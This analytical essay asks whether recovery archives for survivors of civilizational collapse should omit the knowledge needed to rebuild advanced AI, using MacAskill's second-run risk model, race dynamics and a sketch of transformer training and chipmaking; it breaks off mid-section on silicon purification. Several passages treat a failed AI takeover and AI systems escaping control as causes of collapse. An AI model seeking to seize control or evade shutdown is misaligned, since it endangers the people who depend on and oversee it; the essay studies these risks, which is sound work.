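# Whether Recovery Archives Should Withhold the Knowledge Needed to Rebuild Advanced AI

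## Recovery archives and the proposal to leave AI out of them

A recovery archive is a store of knowledge made to help survivors rebuild after civilization collapses. It may be a single book, a library of a few thousand volumes, or a set of ceramic tablets in a salt mine. The people who make these archives mostly assume that more knowledge is better for survivors. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, puts that assumption in doubt. If such a system had caused the collapse, an archive that taught machine learning, chipmaking and computing might help the survivors' descendants build another.

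An archivist who takes this possibility seriously must decide whether to include material on computing before anyone knows how an AI catastrophe will go. The survivors' descendants would open the vault some generations later. Withholding means deliberately leaving the computing material out.

### What the archives are for

The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit that builds very long-lasting data libraries, gives the usual rationale for recovery archives: after a global catastrophe, most collective knowledge would vanish within a decade and rebuilding would take centuries, but a good archive could shorten that time. Other projects, such as the Lifeboat Foundation's text repository InfoPreserver, have much the same aim.

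Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, call such collections "recovery kits" and connect them to a simulation of ten imagined futures of civilization over 1,000 years. In each, a society grows until its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then collapses, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and her co-authors interpret this recovery fraction partly as preserved knowledge. In the seven futures that always end in collapse, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource depletion generally affected the results most. The modellers assumed these values rather than measuring them, so the result is better read as a reason people want recovery kits than as evidence that the kits work.

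More important for the AI question, the model gives each future a fixed yearly chance of an outside disaster, a category that includes misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). That chance stays the same whatever the survivors inherit. The case for withholding knowledge amounts to rejecting this assumption, because some inherited knowledge might both speed up recovery and raise the chance of disaster.

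### How their makers choose the contents

In *A Book For All Seasons*, a 1998 essay in *Science*, the chemist and environmental thinker James Lovelock proposed a single book to preserve scientific knowledge. He counted some thirty civilizations in the past 5,000 years and concluded that humans are tough but civilizations are fragile. He wanted the book to do for knowledge what spores do for the genes of organisms facing drought. It would be a science primer in plain language, as widely owned as the Bible, with topics ranging from lighting a fire to natural selection, the circulation of the blood, thermodynamics and the periodic table.

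Lovelock seems to have chosen facts by how easily people could lose them and how long they would need to rediscover them. The existence of bacteria and viruses easily meets this test. He mentions computers in the essay only as an unsuitable place to keep the text, since survivors would need electricity and working machines to read it. He also expected survivors to want an account of what went wrong and why. According to Science Friday's *How To Survive The Anthropocene*, a version of the book appeared eighteen years later as the essay collection *The Earth and I*.

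The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation devoted to long-term thinking, chose to build a library instead, the Manual for Civilization. According to *The Forever Book* by the writer Kevin Kelly, the foundation's director, Alexander Rose, gathered about 3,000 books in 2014, asking which ones a small community would need to rebuild civilization after a severe setback. The collection covers agriculture, engineering, medicine, literature, philosophy and mathematics, and includes a great deal of science fiction. The foundation also keeps a looser list of possible contents for such projects, which includes manuals on building machine tools, a leaflet on dressing a deer, the text of Wikipedia, and the Internet Archive with its snapshots of the web. An archivist who copied Wikipedia would also preserve its material on machine learning and chipmaking without having chosen either subject.

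The foundation itself has doubts about how much a manual can do. People who lived after the fall of Rome had aqueducts all around them, but the aqueducts were of little use without a society to maintain them. Kelly imagines choosing a collection's contents to produce a particular type of civilization, such as one that avoids religion or one that embraces it. On that view, an archive without AI would be another such design.

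Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, came closest to the question of withholding while writing *The Knowledge* (2014), a 300-page popular guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, he said he chose ideas that make sense as soon as somebody hears them and that save centuries of fumbling. His favourite is germ theory, together with a recipe for glass that readers can use to make a lens and then a microscope. He also wanted each step to be achievable from the one before it. Solar panels fail that test because they need silicon about as pure as microchips do, so he prefers mirrors that concentrate sunlight to drive a steam engine.

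Dartnell gave mathematics one footnote, mainly because he feared it would bore people. Archivists already leave things out to save space, to keep the archive readable and, as the Long Now Foundation points out, because of copyright. Leaving knowledge out because readers might use it successfully would be new.

Dartnell considered omitting gunpowder but decided against it because it is indispensable for quarrying, mining and cutting canals, as well as for muskets. He said that nothing should be "left off the table" in a real recovery handbook, and that the society that inherits the knowledge should decide what to adopt.

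This reasoning is stronger for gunpowder than for advanced AI. A society that regrets adopting gunpowder can pass laws to restrict it, because the harm normally leaves the society in place. With advanced AI, the fear is that the first serious mistake could take away the chance to reconsider. Dartnell's other point still applies well to AI. Computing has many ordinary, practical uses, and an archivist who leaves it out loses those too.

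### The catastrophe the archivist has in mind

Leaving AI out of recovery archives matters only if a catastrophe wrecks industry but leaves people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could destroy civilization, treats this as a real possibility. It says that a civilization-scale catastrophe is not automatically an existential one, and that earlier preparation can protect what survives and help restore it. This could happen in a failed takeover, in which AI systems try to seize control and the struggle brings down power grids and factories.

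The other route to collapse is the human response to AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks the measures that governments might take against AI systems operating outside anyone's control. In the most extreme, authorities shut down power and production on a vast scale, conceivably with nuclear weapons or high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and accept that billions of people may lose reliable food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher warns that contained AI systems could start up again once people restore the infrastructure, and that the only sure remedy is to leave some of the shutdown in place indefinitely. Leaving AI out of recovery archives extends this reasoning from hardware to knowledge.

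If the damage is severe enough, technology falls back by decades or centuries. If the survivors recover, their civilization eventually enters a second run, the period in which it develops advanced AI and faces its dangers again.

### The first statements of the idea

The earliest direct argument for leaving dangerous knowledge out of a recovery archive appears to be an online comment from 2022. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that listed recovery from worst-case catastrophes among its interests, was running a competition for project ideas. One entry, *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, suggested sending paper copies of parts of Wikipedia and the ten most important books to a hundred safe places, including New Zealand, an Antarctic research base and nuclear submarines.

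A commenter agreed with the plan on the condition that the archive's contents be chosen carefully, which in the commenter's view no existing project had done. The commenter reasoned that human causes of collapse are arguably much more likely than natural ones, and that technology makes the human causes possible. An archive that preserves an unbiased sample of today's knowledge, or even just the knowledge people now consider most important, may therefore lead the next civilization into the same kind of catastrophe. A very durable archive might do this to every civilization after that. The commenter gave a mixed set of examples, which would keep thorium reactors but not uranium ones, only clean energy, only the less energy-intensive way of securing a cryptocurrency, and farming methods that cause little suffering, and would leave out literature that glorifies war or natural death.

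AI is not on that list, although the argument plainly covers it. The argument shows that an archive could point survivors towards a dangerous technology, but not that they would miss it without the archive. Withholding the knowledge achieves nothing unless it stops survivors from finding the technology, or at least delays them.

The reactor example also shows how hard it can be to omit one subject without damaging another. Thorium does not sustain a chain reaction by itself, so a thorium reactor needs uranium or plutonium to start. It then turns the thorium into another form of uranium. An archivist could not properly explain thorium reactors without discussing uranium.

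Another comment in the same thread pointed to a post about continuing alignment research after a global catastrophe. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. One forum post on that subject, *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, does mention AI and starts from a premise close to the archivist's. A collapse might delay work on AI capabilities by decades, centuries or longer, while basic theoretical work on alignment could continue because it needs little equipment. The post therefore calls for archives of alignment research in many places, on paper and on more durable media, and for havens where researchers could keep working.

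The alignment post discusses AI but proposes only adding material, while the commenter wanted to withhold dangerous knowledge and did not mention AI. The two ideas are easy to combine, but hardly anybody seems to have done so in print, so the combined proposal has not received the criticism that a worked-out plan would attract.

### What would have to go

"Leave out AI" is too vague an instruction for an archivist to follow, because it could refer to at least three bodies of knowledge. Machine learning is the methods by which programs learn abilities from data, including the designs and training procedures behind today's AI systems. Semiconductor manufacture is the making of chips, from purified silicon to the finished processor. General computing covers everything else that makes computers useful, including programming, operating systems, numerical methods and the logic of circuits.

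Existing plans tend to include more of the knowledge needed to rebuild AI than their makers may have intended. *Civilization Recovery Kits*, another forum proposal from 2022, would give survivors a laptop holding an offline Wikipedia, selected textbooks, mathematical and scientific software and the Linux kernel. The kit would preserve general computing by design, and the encyclopaedia would also preserve some machine learning. One reader wanted to add every United States patent, which would add extensive material on chipmaking. Software archives such as GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, which stores program code on long-lasting film, include even more of this knowledge.

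The archivist also has to decide how much to withhold. The mildest version leaves out instructions, such as training code and detailed recipes, but keeps a general account of the subject. A stricter version leaves out the whole subject, including any chapter or encyclopaedia entry on machine learning. The strictest removes any mention that AI ever existed, which would mean cutting material from histories, newspapers and the science fiction in the Manual for Civilization as well as from technical works. The archivist would also have to hide the cause of the collapse, which Lovelock thought survivors would most want to know.

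Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, take the opposite position. They propose a data store on the Moon that would work like an aircraft's black box, recording the mistakes and events that led to the disaster. They expect people who know that record to take catastrophic risks more seriously than the present civilization does. If they are right, the strictest form of withholding would remove a useful warning along with the dangerous knowledge.

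How much to leave out depends on what makes the knowledge dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term information hazard for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, which are dangerous specifics such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from idea hazards, which are general ideas that are dangerous even without the details. If advanced AI is mainly a data hazard, leaving out the instructions may be enough. But if the danger is the mere idea that a large enough network, trained on enough data, acquires general abilities, a two-page summary could cause most of the harm, and only the stricter versions of the proposal would exclude it.

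The term "infohazard" can also be applied too broadly to be useful. A commenter on *Civilization Recovery Kits* called technology as a whole "one big infohazard" and wanted archives to concentrate on healthcare, agriculture and education. That may be sensible advice for the first generations after a collapse, whose needs are simple. But applying the label to all technology gives an archivist no way to distinguish a chip factory from a steam engine, and the case for withholding AI depends on that distinction.

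Whether an archivist should remove any given material depends on two questions. The first is whether delaying advanced AI would help the survivors' descendants. They might use the extra time to build wiser institutions, or they might face the old problem with less help. The second is whether removing the material would cause a delay, given that the knowledge could survive in libraries, hard drives, salvaged machines and people's memories, and that humans have already worked it out once. If the answer to either question is no, the proposal fails. Whatever the answers, the survivors go without the removed material.

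## Whether withholding would make a second attempt at AI safer

Withholding helps only if survivors who rebuild AI late, or without instructions, face less risk than survivors who rebuild it early with an archive to guide them. The existing debate is mostly about how dangerous a second attempt would be compared with the first, which is a slightly different question. It is still the best place to start, because it supplies the quantities an archivist has to compare.

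### MacAskill's model

The philosopher William MacAskill points out that a civilization could survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and then lose its technology to a pandemic or a nuclear war. Its descendants would then have to face the arrival of superintelligence again, though people who worry about humanity's long-term future often picture it happening only once. MacAskill calls the extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who must keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

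His model has three quantities. The first-run risk, p, is the chance that the first passage ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If civilization avoids that, q is the chance of a later setback that returns technology to the level of at least a century before. The second-run risk, p₂, is the chance of existential catastrophe when the survivors' descendants try again. For the second run to end in disaster, civilization must pass the first run, suffer the setback and then fail, so the added risk is

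(1 − p) × q × p₂.

If the first-run risk, the chance of a setback and the second-run risk are all 10%, the second run adds 0.9 of a percentage point to the original 10%. MacAskill also tries the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for all existential risk this century. With a 10% chance of a setback and an equally dangerous second run, the total rises from about 17% to 18.4%. He suspects the second run would be more dangerous, and gives an example with a first-run risk of 5%, a second-run risk of 20% and a 10% chance of a setback. The second run then adds about two percentage points, or two-fifths of the first-run risk.

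The archivist's problem differs from MacAskill's in the factor (1 − p). He lists a failed AI takeover among the possible setbacks, but his formula assumes that civilization has already got through its first run when the setback comes. Someone stocking an archive against an AI catastrophe assumes that AI has already caused the collapse, and that a second run follows if the survivors recover fully. In that case, neither (1 − p) nor q reduces the risk. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, the survivors face a risk of 20%, whereas his formula adds two percentage points.

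The archivist fills the vault before knowing whether a collapse will happen. The probability of collapse doesn't affect whether the benefits of withholding outweigh the drawbacks, because it multiplies both equally.

### How much safety withholding has to buy

Let r be the chance that the survivors recover fully and p the risk in the second run that follows. A subscript 1 marks an archive that includes the knowledge needed for AI, and a subscript 0 marks one that leaves it out. A good outcome requires both recovery and a safe second run, so the archivist should withhold only if

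r₀(1 − p₀) > r₁(1 − p₁).

MacAskill puts the chance of regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves eight million alive. A value of 0.95 for r₁ is therefore a little cautious. The value for p₁ is his 20%. The chance of recovery without the missing material is set at 0.93, a placeholder, since nobody has measured how losing computing would affect recovery.

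With the knowledge, the chance of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. Without it, the chance is 0.93 × (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the second-run risk. This exceeds 0.76 only if p₀ is below 18.3%, so withholding must cut the risk from 20% by about 1.7 percentage points to break even.

The calculation assumes that the gap in the survivors' knowledge lasts, so this target is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the gap has only a 10% chance of lasting, because somebody might find an old hard drive or work the methods out again, and that the omission harms the survivors either way. The average cut still has to be 1.7 points, so in the one case out of ten where the gap lasts, withholding would have to cut the risk by about 17 points, from 20% to below 3%.

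In general, if h is the chance that the gap holds, the necessary cut is (1 − p₁)(r₁/r₀ − 1)/h. The table gives this cut in percentage points for several reductions in the chance of recovery, with r₁ fixed at 0.95 and p₁ at 20%.

| Chance of recovery without the knowledge | Gap certain to hold | 50% chance of holding | 10% chance of holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.93 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17.2 |
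| 0.90 | 4.4 | 8.9 | impossible |
| 0.85 | 9.4 | 18.8 | impossible |

The impossible entries are cases where withholding would have to remove more than the full 20%. Even if withholding lowers the chance of recovery by only two points, no reduction is large enough once the chance of the gap holding falls below about 9%.

The assumption that survivors suffer the harm of withholding whether or not it works is harsh. A hard drive that restores machine learning would probably restore some useful computing too, removing part of the harm along with the benefit. If all of the harm disappeared in such cases, the threshold would return to 1.7 points, however small the chance that withholding works. The true figure presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between 1.7 and 17, and much of the case for withholding depends on where in that range the archivist thinks the survivors will be.

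The rule also treats a failed recovery as being as bad as an AI catastrophe. Some might reasonably disagree, since people would still be alive even if humanity never regained industry. If that future is worth half as much as a full and safe recovery, the first bar falls from 1.7 points to about 0.6. The rule also ignores the hardship of a slower recovery that eventually succeeds, and counting it would push the bar the other way.

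MacAskill extends his model to allow for repeated collapses. With a constant risk p on every run and a chance q of a further setback after each run that avoids existential catastrophe, the eventual risk is p/(1 − (1 − p)q), which is roughly double a modest p when q is one half. The archivist's rule still holds if every generation of survivors opens the same durable archive and faces the same odds, because the chance of eventually reaching safety then always rises with r(1 − p). The archive that is best for one cycle is therefore best for any number of them.

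### Why the second run might be more dangerous than the first

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect a second attempt at AI to be riskier. Governments after a collapse may be worse than today's. The first civilization will have used up the easiest resources, making it harder to industrialise again. Survivors may also inherit dangerous technologies without the habits of caution that developed with them. An argument from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one, underlies these reasons. MacAskill thinks present society is unusually democratic and liberal for its level of technology, and is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If so, a second attempt would probably go worse.

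The argument from regression to the mean is much weaker after a failed takeover. MacAskill applies it to a society that is doing well, but the archivist is planning for one that did badly enough for its AI systems to wreck it. If the failure came from that society's unusual recklessness, regression predicts that its successors will do better.

One reader doubted MacAskill's argument because they thought that people rebuilding their institutions could see how the old ones had failed and escape the entrenched incentives that keep a bad arrangement in place. Another supported it, reasoning that a world government would probably prevent many global catastrophes, so a civilization that suffers one is more likely to have been decentralised and liberal beforehand, and its successor is less likely to be. MacAskill said that other people had challenged his claim about values and that he did not think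 the case for it was very strong.

The fullest reply came from Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He expects a later civilization to try hard to recover the earlier one's knowledge, partly from curiosity and partly because anyone who knew which technologies had succeeded would have a large commercial advantage. He thinks that even if the technical work on alignment were lost, it would be obvious very early that the previous civilization had built something like human-level AI. That knowledge would transform the politics of AI and might well make the problem easier the second time. But he also warns that investors who knew that deep learning worked would fund it sooner, and that progress might be even faster than it is now.

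All of this affects p₂ as a whole, but the archivist's rule depends on the difference between p₁ and p₀. The survivors would face poor soil, depleted mines and a bad constitution with either archive. A high second-run risk makes withholding a little more attractive, because there is more risk to remove and because less is lost if a recovery fails that would have ended in disaster anyway. At a second-run risk of 50%, for instance, the bar in the first example drops from 1.7 points to 1.1. But a high risk is not by itself a reason to think that leaving out a chapter on machine learning would lower it.

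### Chance and ignorance

MacAskill's formula has a more basic problem because it treats the second run as independent of the first. A commenter named Simon objected that some risks do not work like that, and compared a fair coin with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, though nobody knows which. Before the first toss, both have a 50% chance of landing heads. If the first toss lands heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the second, but the trick coin is certain to land heads again.

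Alignment could resemble the trick coin. Perhaps enough data and effort will solve it by brute force, or perhaps they won't, and the 10% or 20% chance that people give to disaster reflects their uncertainty about which is true. If so, a civilization that has aligned its AI once can do it again, and the second run adds no new risk from misalignment. Ord called this a key point in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies* and added that most real cases lie between the two coins, because people are unsure which of several levels of chance they face. MacAskill accepted that the second-run risk from misaligned AI must therefore be lower than his formula implies, but he thought engineered pandemics looked more like a matter of chance.

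After a failed takeover, the same reasoning makes a second attempt at advanced AI look more dangerous. The first attempt went badly, and if that outcome was inevitable rather than a matter of chance, the second will go badly too.

Suppose, for illustration, that people are evenly divided between an optimistic view of AI, on which each run carries a 5% risk, and a pessimistic view, on which each run carries a 35% risk. The average is 20%. A civilization that passes its first run should shift towards the optimistic view, and its estimate for the second run falls to about 17%. A civilization that fails and has survivors should shift towards the pessimistic view, and its estimate rises to about 31%. The second shift is larger because a failure is seven times as likely on the pessimistic view, while a success is about one and a half times as likely on the optimistic one.

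A failed AI takeover would be mixed evidence about the risk of a second attempt. The AI systems attacked, so alignment failed, but people stopped them, so control did not fail completely. An archive may also be opened after a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI, in which case survivors would learn little about how dangerous AI is. Still, an archivist concerned mainly with AI catastrophes should probably assume that a second attempt would be riskier than today's estimates for the first.

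Whether withholding would reduce that higher risk depends on why the first run failed. If alignment is just very hard, a hundred years without computers won't make it easier. If the first civilization failed because its companies and governments hurried, a later one might do better, but withholding would help only if the delay stopped it from hurrying. In replying to Simon, MacAskill remarked that worlds where AI takeover is very likely or very unlikely, and nobody can change this, are not the interesting ones for deciding what to do. They still matter to the archivist, because survivors there would be harmed by the missing knowledge without being any safer. If the archivist thinks there is a 50% chance that the timing of the second run makes no difference to its danger, then for withholding to be worthwhile, it has to reduce the danger twice as much in the worlds where timing does matter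 as it would if timing were certain to matter.

### What a delay could change

Withholding knowledge from an archive would delay the start of AI development, but it would not control the pace once the survivors' descendants had begun. People who want to slow AI today say that time helps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems it poses. The plan he was promoting would lengthen the last and most dangerous stage of development, spreading it over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of the single year it might take on the current course.

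The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a model in which the difference is easy to see. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger in any month has two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows, and it builds up with every gain in ability. Safety knowledge reduces both. In symbols, the monthly hazard is

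[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S),

where F is the ability of the best systems, h and k set the size of the two hazards, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Slowing down therefore lets researchers learn more before they reach each level of ability, but it also exposes everyone to the risks at each level for more months. If nobody learns anything about safety, slowing down only lengthens the exposure, and in the calibration neither competing laboratories nor an industry under a common rule would choose to do it.

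Gan does not consider the kind of delay that a gap in an archive would cause. Until someone rebuilt AI, people would not be exposed to any AI systems, but they would have none to learn from either. A century's delay would therefore postpone the danger without reducing it. The delay would help only if something besides AI research improved in the meantime.

Other work on timing supports the idea that the early years are the least useful for safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress while researchers lack the systems that will matter most, then a "safety windfall" once they can study those systems. In some of his scenarios, it is best to hurry through the first period and pause briefly in the second. Part of his reason for hurrying is that people now alive die while they wait. An archivist concerned with distant generations may set that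 reason aside, but the windfall doesn't depend on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses and finds that delaying the pause helps only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have faded. Both conditions seem likely to apply to a pause that comes before anyone has a computer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In *AGI Ruin*, he says they lack a textbook from the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work. His example is that for decades most neural networks used a complicated component that transmitted training signals badly, until researchers found that a much simpler one did better. Survivors of a failed takeover would have had one of those retries, after terrible harm. A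 delay gives them the hundred years, but they benefit from the retry only if somebody records what went wrong.

An archive could still affect the pace of development. A complete recipe could take a society from no AI to very capable AI in a few years, with hardly any time to study weaker systems on the way. People who had to find each method for themselves would live with weak AI for longer, as the first civilization did, and might learn from its smaller accidents. In Gan's terms, they would have more safety knowledge when they reached the dangerous levels.

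This is probably the best argument for leaving out the methods, but it fails if the survivors already have many fast chips when they rediscover those methods. In that situation, known as a compute overhang, AI capabilities could jump suddenly.

### Rivals and the prize

Gan's results also show how much could be gained if a delay led to a less intense race. With three competing laboratories, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If three laboratories compete but arriving early doesn't improve their chance of winning the commercial prize, they take 55 months and the risk is 12%. Under a common rule it is 6%. These are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts, but the differences are far larger than the 1.7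 points that withholding has to achieve.

Withholding knowledge of AI from the archive would not in itself favour a second attempt with fewer rivals or one with more. Survivors might have fewer rivals if one state had come to dominate by the time anyone rediscovered machine learning. They might equally have more, since a longer recovery gives more countries time to industrialise.

Withholding could even intensify the race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its findings at once, all of them slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead. An archive that everyone can read is a weak version of this, since it gives readers the same starting point but can't make them share what they find afterwards. If the archive leaves out the methods, the first group to work them out has a lead and a reason to hide it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI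 Race Experiment* (2026) found that when people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind.

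The argument about the prize is more favourable to withholding. Today's companies spend enormous sums on AI because they have seen it work. Survivors who did not know it could work would have less reason to build it, and investors less reason to fund it. Putz's worry about faster progress in a second run is a worry about survivors knowing that AI can work.

But only the strictest form of withholding would hide how valuable advanced AI can be, and it would also hide the disaster, which is a strong reason to be careful. A society that knows nothing about either will discover the value for itself as soon as its early systems make money. It will then race much as the first society did, but without any warning. Withholding would therefore delay the race, but might not make it any less intense.

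### Memory, institutions and the dangers of waiting

If caution comes from remembering the catastrophe, it will weaken the longer a second attempt is delayed. After a mild setback of a few decades, people who lived through the catastrophe could still be in charge when AI becomes possible again. With a longer delay, more of the people in charge would be descendants who know the catastrophe only as a story.

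MacAskill doubts that memory helps much in either case. He does not think the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for Covid-19, let alone that the plagues of Justinian's time did. A commenter replied that earlier pandemics probably improved the response to Covid-19, and mentioned how quickly scientists developed vaccines. Both may be right, because popular fear of influenza had faded within a century while virology and vaccine-making had advanced. If that is a fair guide, later generations get their protection from technical knowledge that people keep using and adding to, and delay alone does not provide that knowledge.

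Time might still improve institutions. A society 250 years after the collapse may have courts, regulators and treaties that a society after 150 years lacks, and it could apply them to AI without having studied AI. This seems to be the most plausible benefit of simple delay, but it is very hard to estimate. Institutions decay as well as mature, and arguments about whether a new civilization would be better governed than the present one are little help in judging whether it would be better governed in its third century than in its second.

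This possible gain has to be weighed against the danger of waiting. Bostrom summarises a simple 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to build superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background danger. By that standard, a delay during which safety does not improve is a loss if there is any background danger.

The loss from a delay depends on when it happens. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at about 0.01% a century, so an extra hundred years of farming and steam engines would add almost no existential risk. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 this century. An archive that omits AI but teaches biology and chemistry could lengthen the period in which people can make a deadly pathogen but have no advanced AI to help defend against it. If one extra century at that stage carried Ord's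 full risk, withholding would have to cut the second-run risk by about 4.5 points instead of 1.7, even if the gap were certain to hold.

That is probably too high, because part of Ord's figure may reflect the help AI could give someone designing a pathogen. An archive that also left out chipmaking would hold back biotechnology, and so postpone some of the danger along with the AI. But the survivors would then have lost far more than machine learning, which would lower the chance of recovery, r₀.

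## What it takes to rebuild advanced AI, and which part an archive can supply

An archive can delay advanced AI only by omitting something it could have supplied. To rebuild advanced AI, the survivors' descendants would need a learning method, software, training data, chips, electricity and skilled people. Text can convey almost all of the method. It helps much less with producing chips and skilled people, which would take a long time whatever the archive contained.

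| Input | Text that describes it | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning method | Four pages for the core, a small book for the refinements | A working computer and university mathematics |
| Software | Millions of lines in its present form, far fewer for a basic system | Programmers, and machines to test it on |
| Training data | The data is itself text, about 75 million books' worth for a large model | A society that keeps its writing in digital form |
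| Chips | Shelves of textbooks, plus records that companies keep secret | Very pure materials, precision machines, thousands of suppliers |
| Electricity | A few chapters | Metal, turbines, and fuel or falling water |
| Skilled people | Only part of what they know | Years of practice, preferably beside somebody who already has the skill |

### A method that fits on four pages

Today's language models use a transformer, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *microgpt*, a teaching program that trains a tiny transformer and then uses it to generate text. The program is 200 lines of Python code, which would fill four pages at fifty lines per page, and it needs no outside code libraries.

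The program studies a list of first names and learns to make up new ones. To predict the next letter of a name, it goes through these steps:

1. It gives each letter of the alphabet a number, and uses one more number to mark where a name begins and ends. That makes 27 symbols.
2. It looks up a list of 16 adjustable numbers for the current letter and another 16 for the letter's position in the name, and adds the two lists together.
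3. It compares the current letter with every letter so far and mixes in information from the ones that seem relevant. This step is known as attention.
4. It passes the result through a small network that expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces any negative ones with zero, and reduces them to 16 again.
5. It converts these 16 numbers into a probability for each of the 27 symbols.

Attention is the least obvious step. From each letter's list the program calculates three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current letter's query q by the key k of each letter so far, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The weight on letter t is then

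exp(q·k_t / √d) ÷ (the sum of exp(q·k_s / √d) over all letters s so far),

where d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to one, and the program uses them to average the letters' values. It does this four times side by side, with different adjustable numbers each time.

At first the adjustable numbers are random, and so are the predictions. To train them, the program takes a real name and calculates an error of −log p for each prediction, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The error is largest when the program gave the correct symbol a very low probability. The program uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the average error, then nudges every number in the direction that reduces it. After training on 1,000 names, it can write its own by repeatedly picking a letter according to its probabilities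 and adding it to the name.

The model has 4,192 adjustable numbers and trains in about a minute on a laptop. Training lowers its error from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 symbols, to about 2.4, equivalent to guessing among 11. Karpathy writes in the program's opening note that "everything else is just efficiency." Commercial models use essentially the same steps, but they repeat steps 3 and 4 through many layers, with much longer lists.

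One reader of MacAskill's argument about second runs similarly thought that the most important algorithmic insights would fit in a small book, if survivors were willing to do a lot of grunt work to implement them. That seems about right. The book would need chapters on what the teaching program skips, such as breaking text into word fragments, spreading the work over many processors, and the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

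An archivist could remove the four-page program without damaging much else. The mathematics would have to stay, because engineers need calculus and matrices for bridges and power grids, and doctors need probability. The archive would omit only the way the program combines them. But one surviving copy would undo the omission, since a programmer could type in only four pages within an afternoon. If no copy survived, the delay would depend on how long people took to work the method out again. The method's length is a poor guide to that, because even a short formula can take centuries to find.

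### Software and data

The efficiency that Karpathy sets aside makes an enormous difference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each adjustable number, for every piece of text. The name generator needs roughly 200 million operations. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, trained on ten trillion pieces of text, needs about 6 × 10²⁵, which is some 300,000 trillion times as many. At the laptop's pace, that would take more than 600 billion years. A commenter on Karpathy's program rewrote it to run about 250 times faster, but at that speed the training would still take a couple of billion years. Only a great many better chips can close that gap.

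The 200 lines also depend on much more software, including the Python language, an operating system and the tools that translate code into instructions for a processor. The Linux kernel alone, which *Civilization Recovery Kits* would put on its laptop, has tens of millions of lines. Survivors would not need these particular programs, though. Karpathy's readers soon rewrote his program in other languages, including Rust, Zig and Julia, and a society with its own computers would write its own tools.

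The first civilization built its first electronic computers in the 1940s and had Fortran, a practical high-level language, by 1957. Survivors could redo much of that software work while building the machines, since they would need machines to test it on. Leaving all software out of an archive would therefore probably add years of delay rather than generations. It would hinder every use of computers, and AI would be one of the last uses to be developed.

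An archive of printed books can neither supply nor withhold the training data, because it holds too little text. A training set of ten trillion pieces of text is about 7.5 trillion words, or 75 million books of 100,000 words each. The Long Now Foundation's 3,000 books would provide about one part in 25,000 of that. Survivors would have to produce nearly all of the data themselves, by writing on computers for some decades and scanning what they had on paper. They might need less if they found a more efficient training method, since a child learns to speak from far fewer words. But the foundation's looser list of possible contents includes snapshots of the web, and a digital archive of those would give survivors ready-made training data even if the archivist had removed every page about machine learning.

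### Making a chip

Chipmakers start with quartz, which they heat with carbon in an electric furnace to obtain silicon about 98% pure. This is pure enough for alloys but not for electronics, so they react the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid, distil the liquid repeatedly, and use hydrogen to deposit silicon from it onto hot rods. The impurities that matter then amount to less than one part in a billion. They melt this silicon, pull a single large crystal from the melt and saw it into thin discs called wafers.

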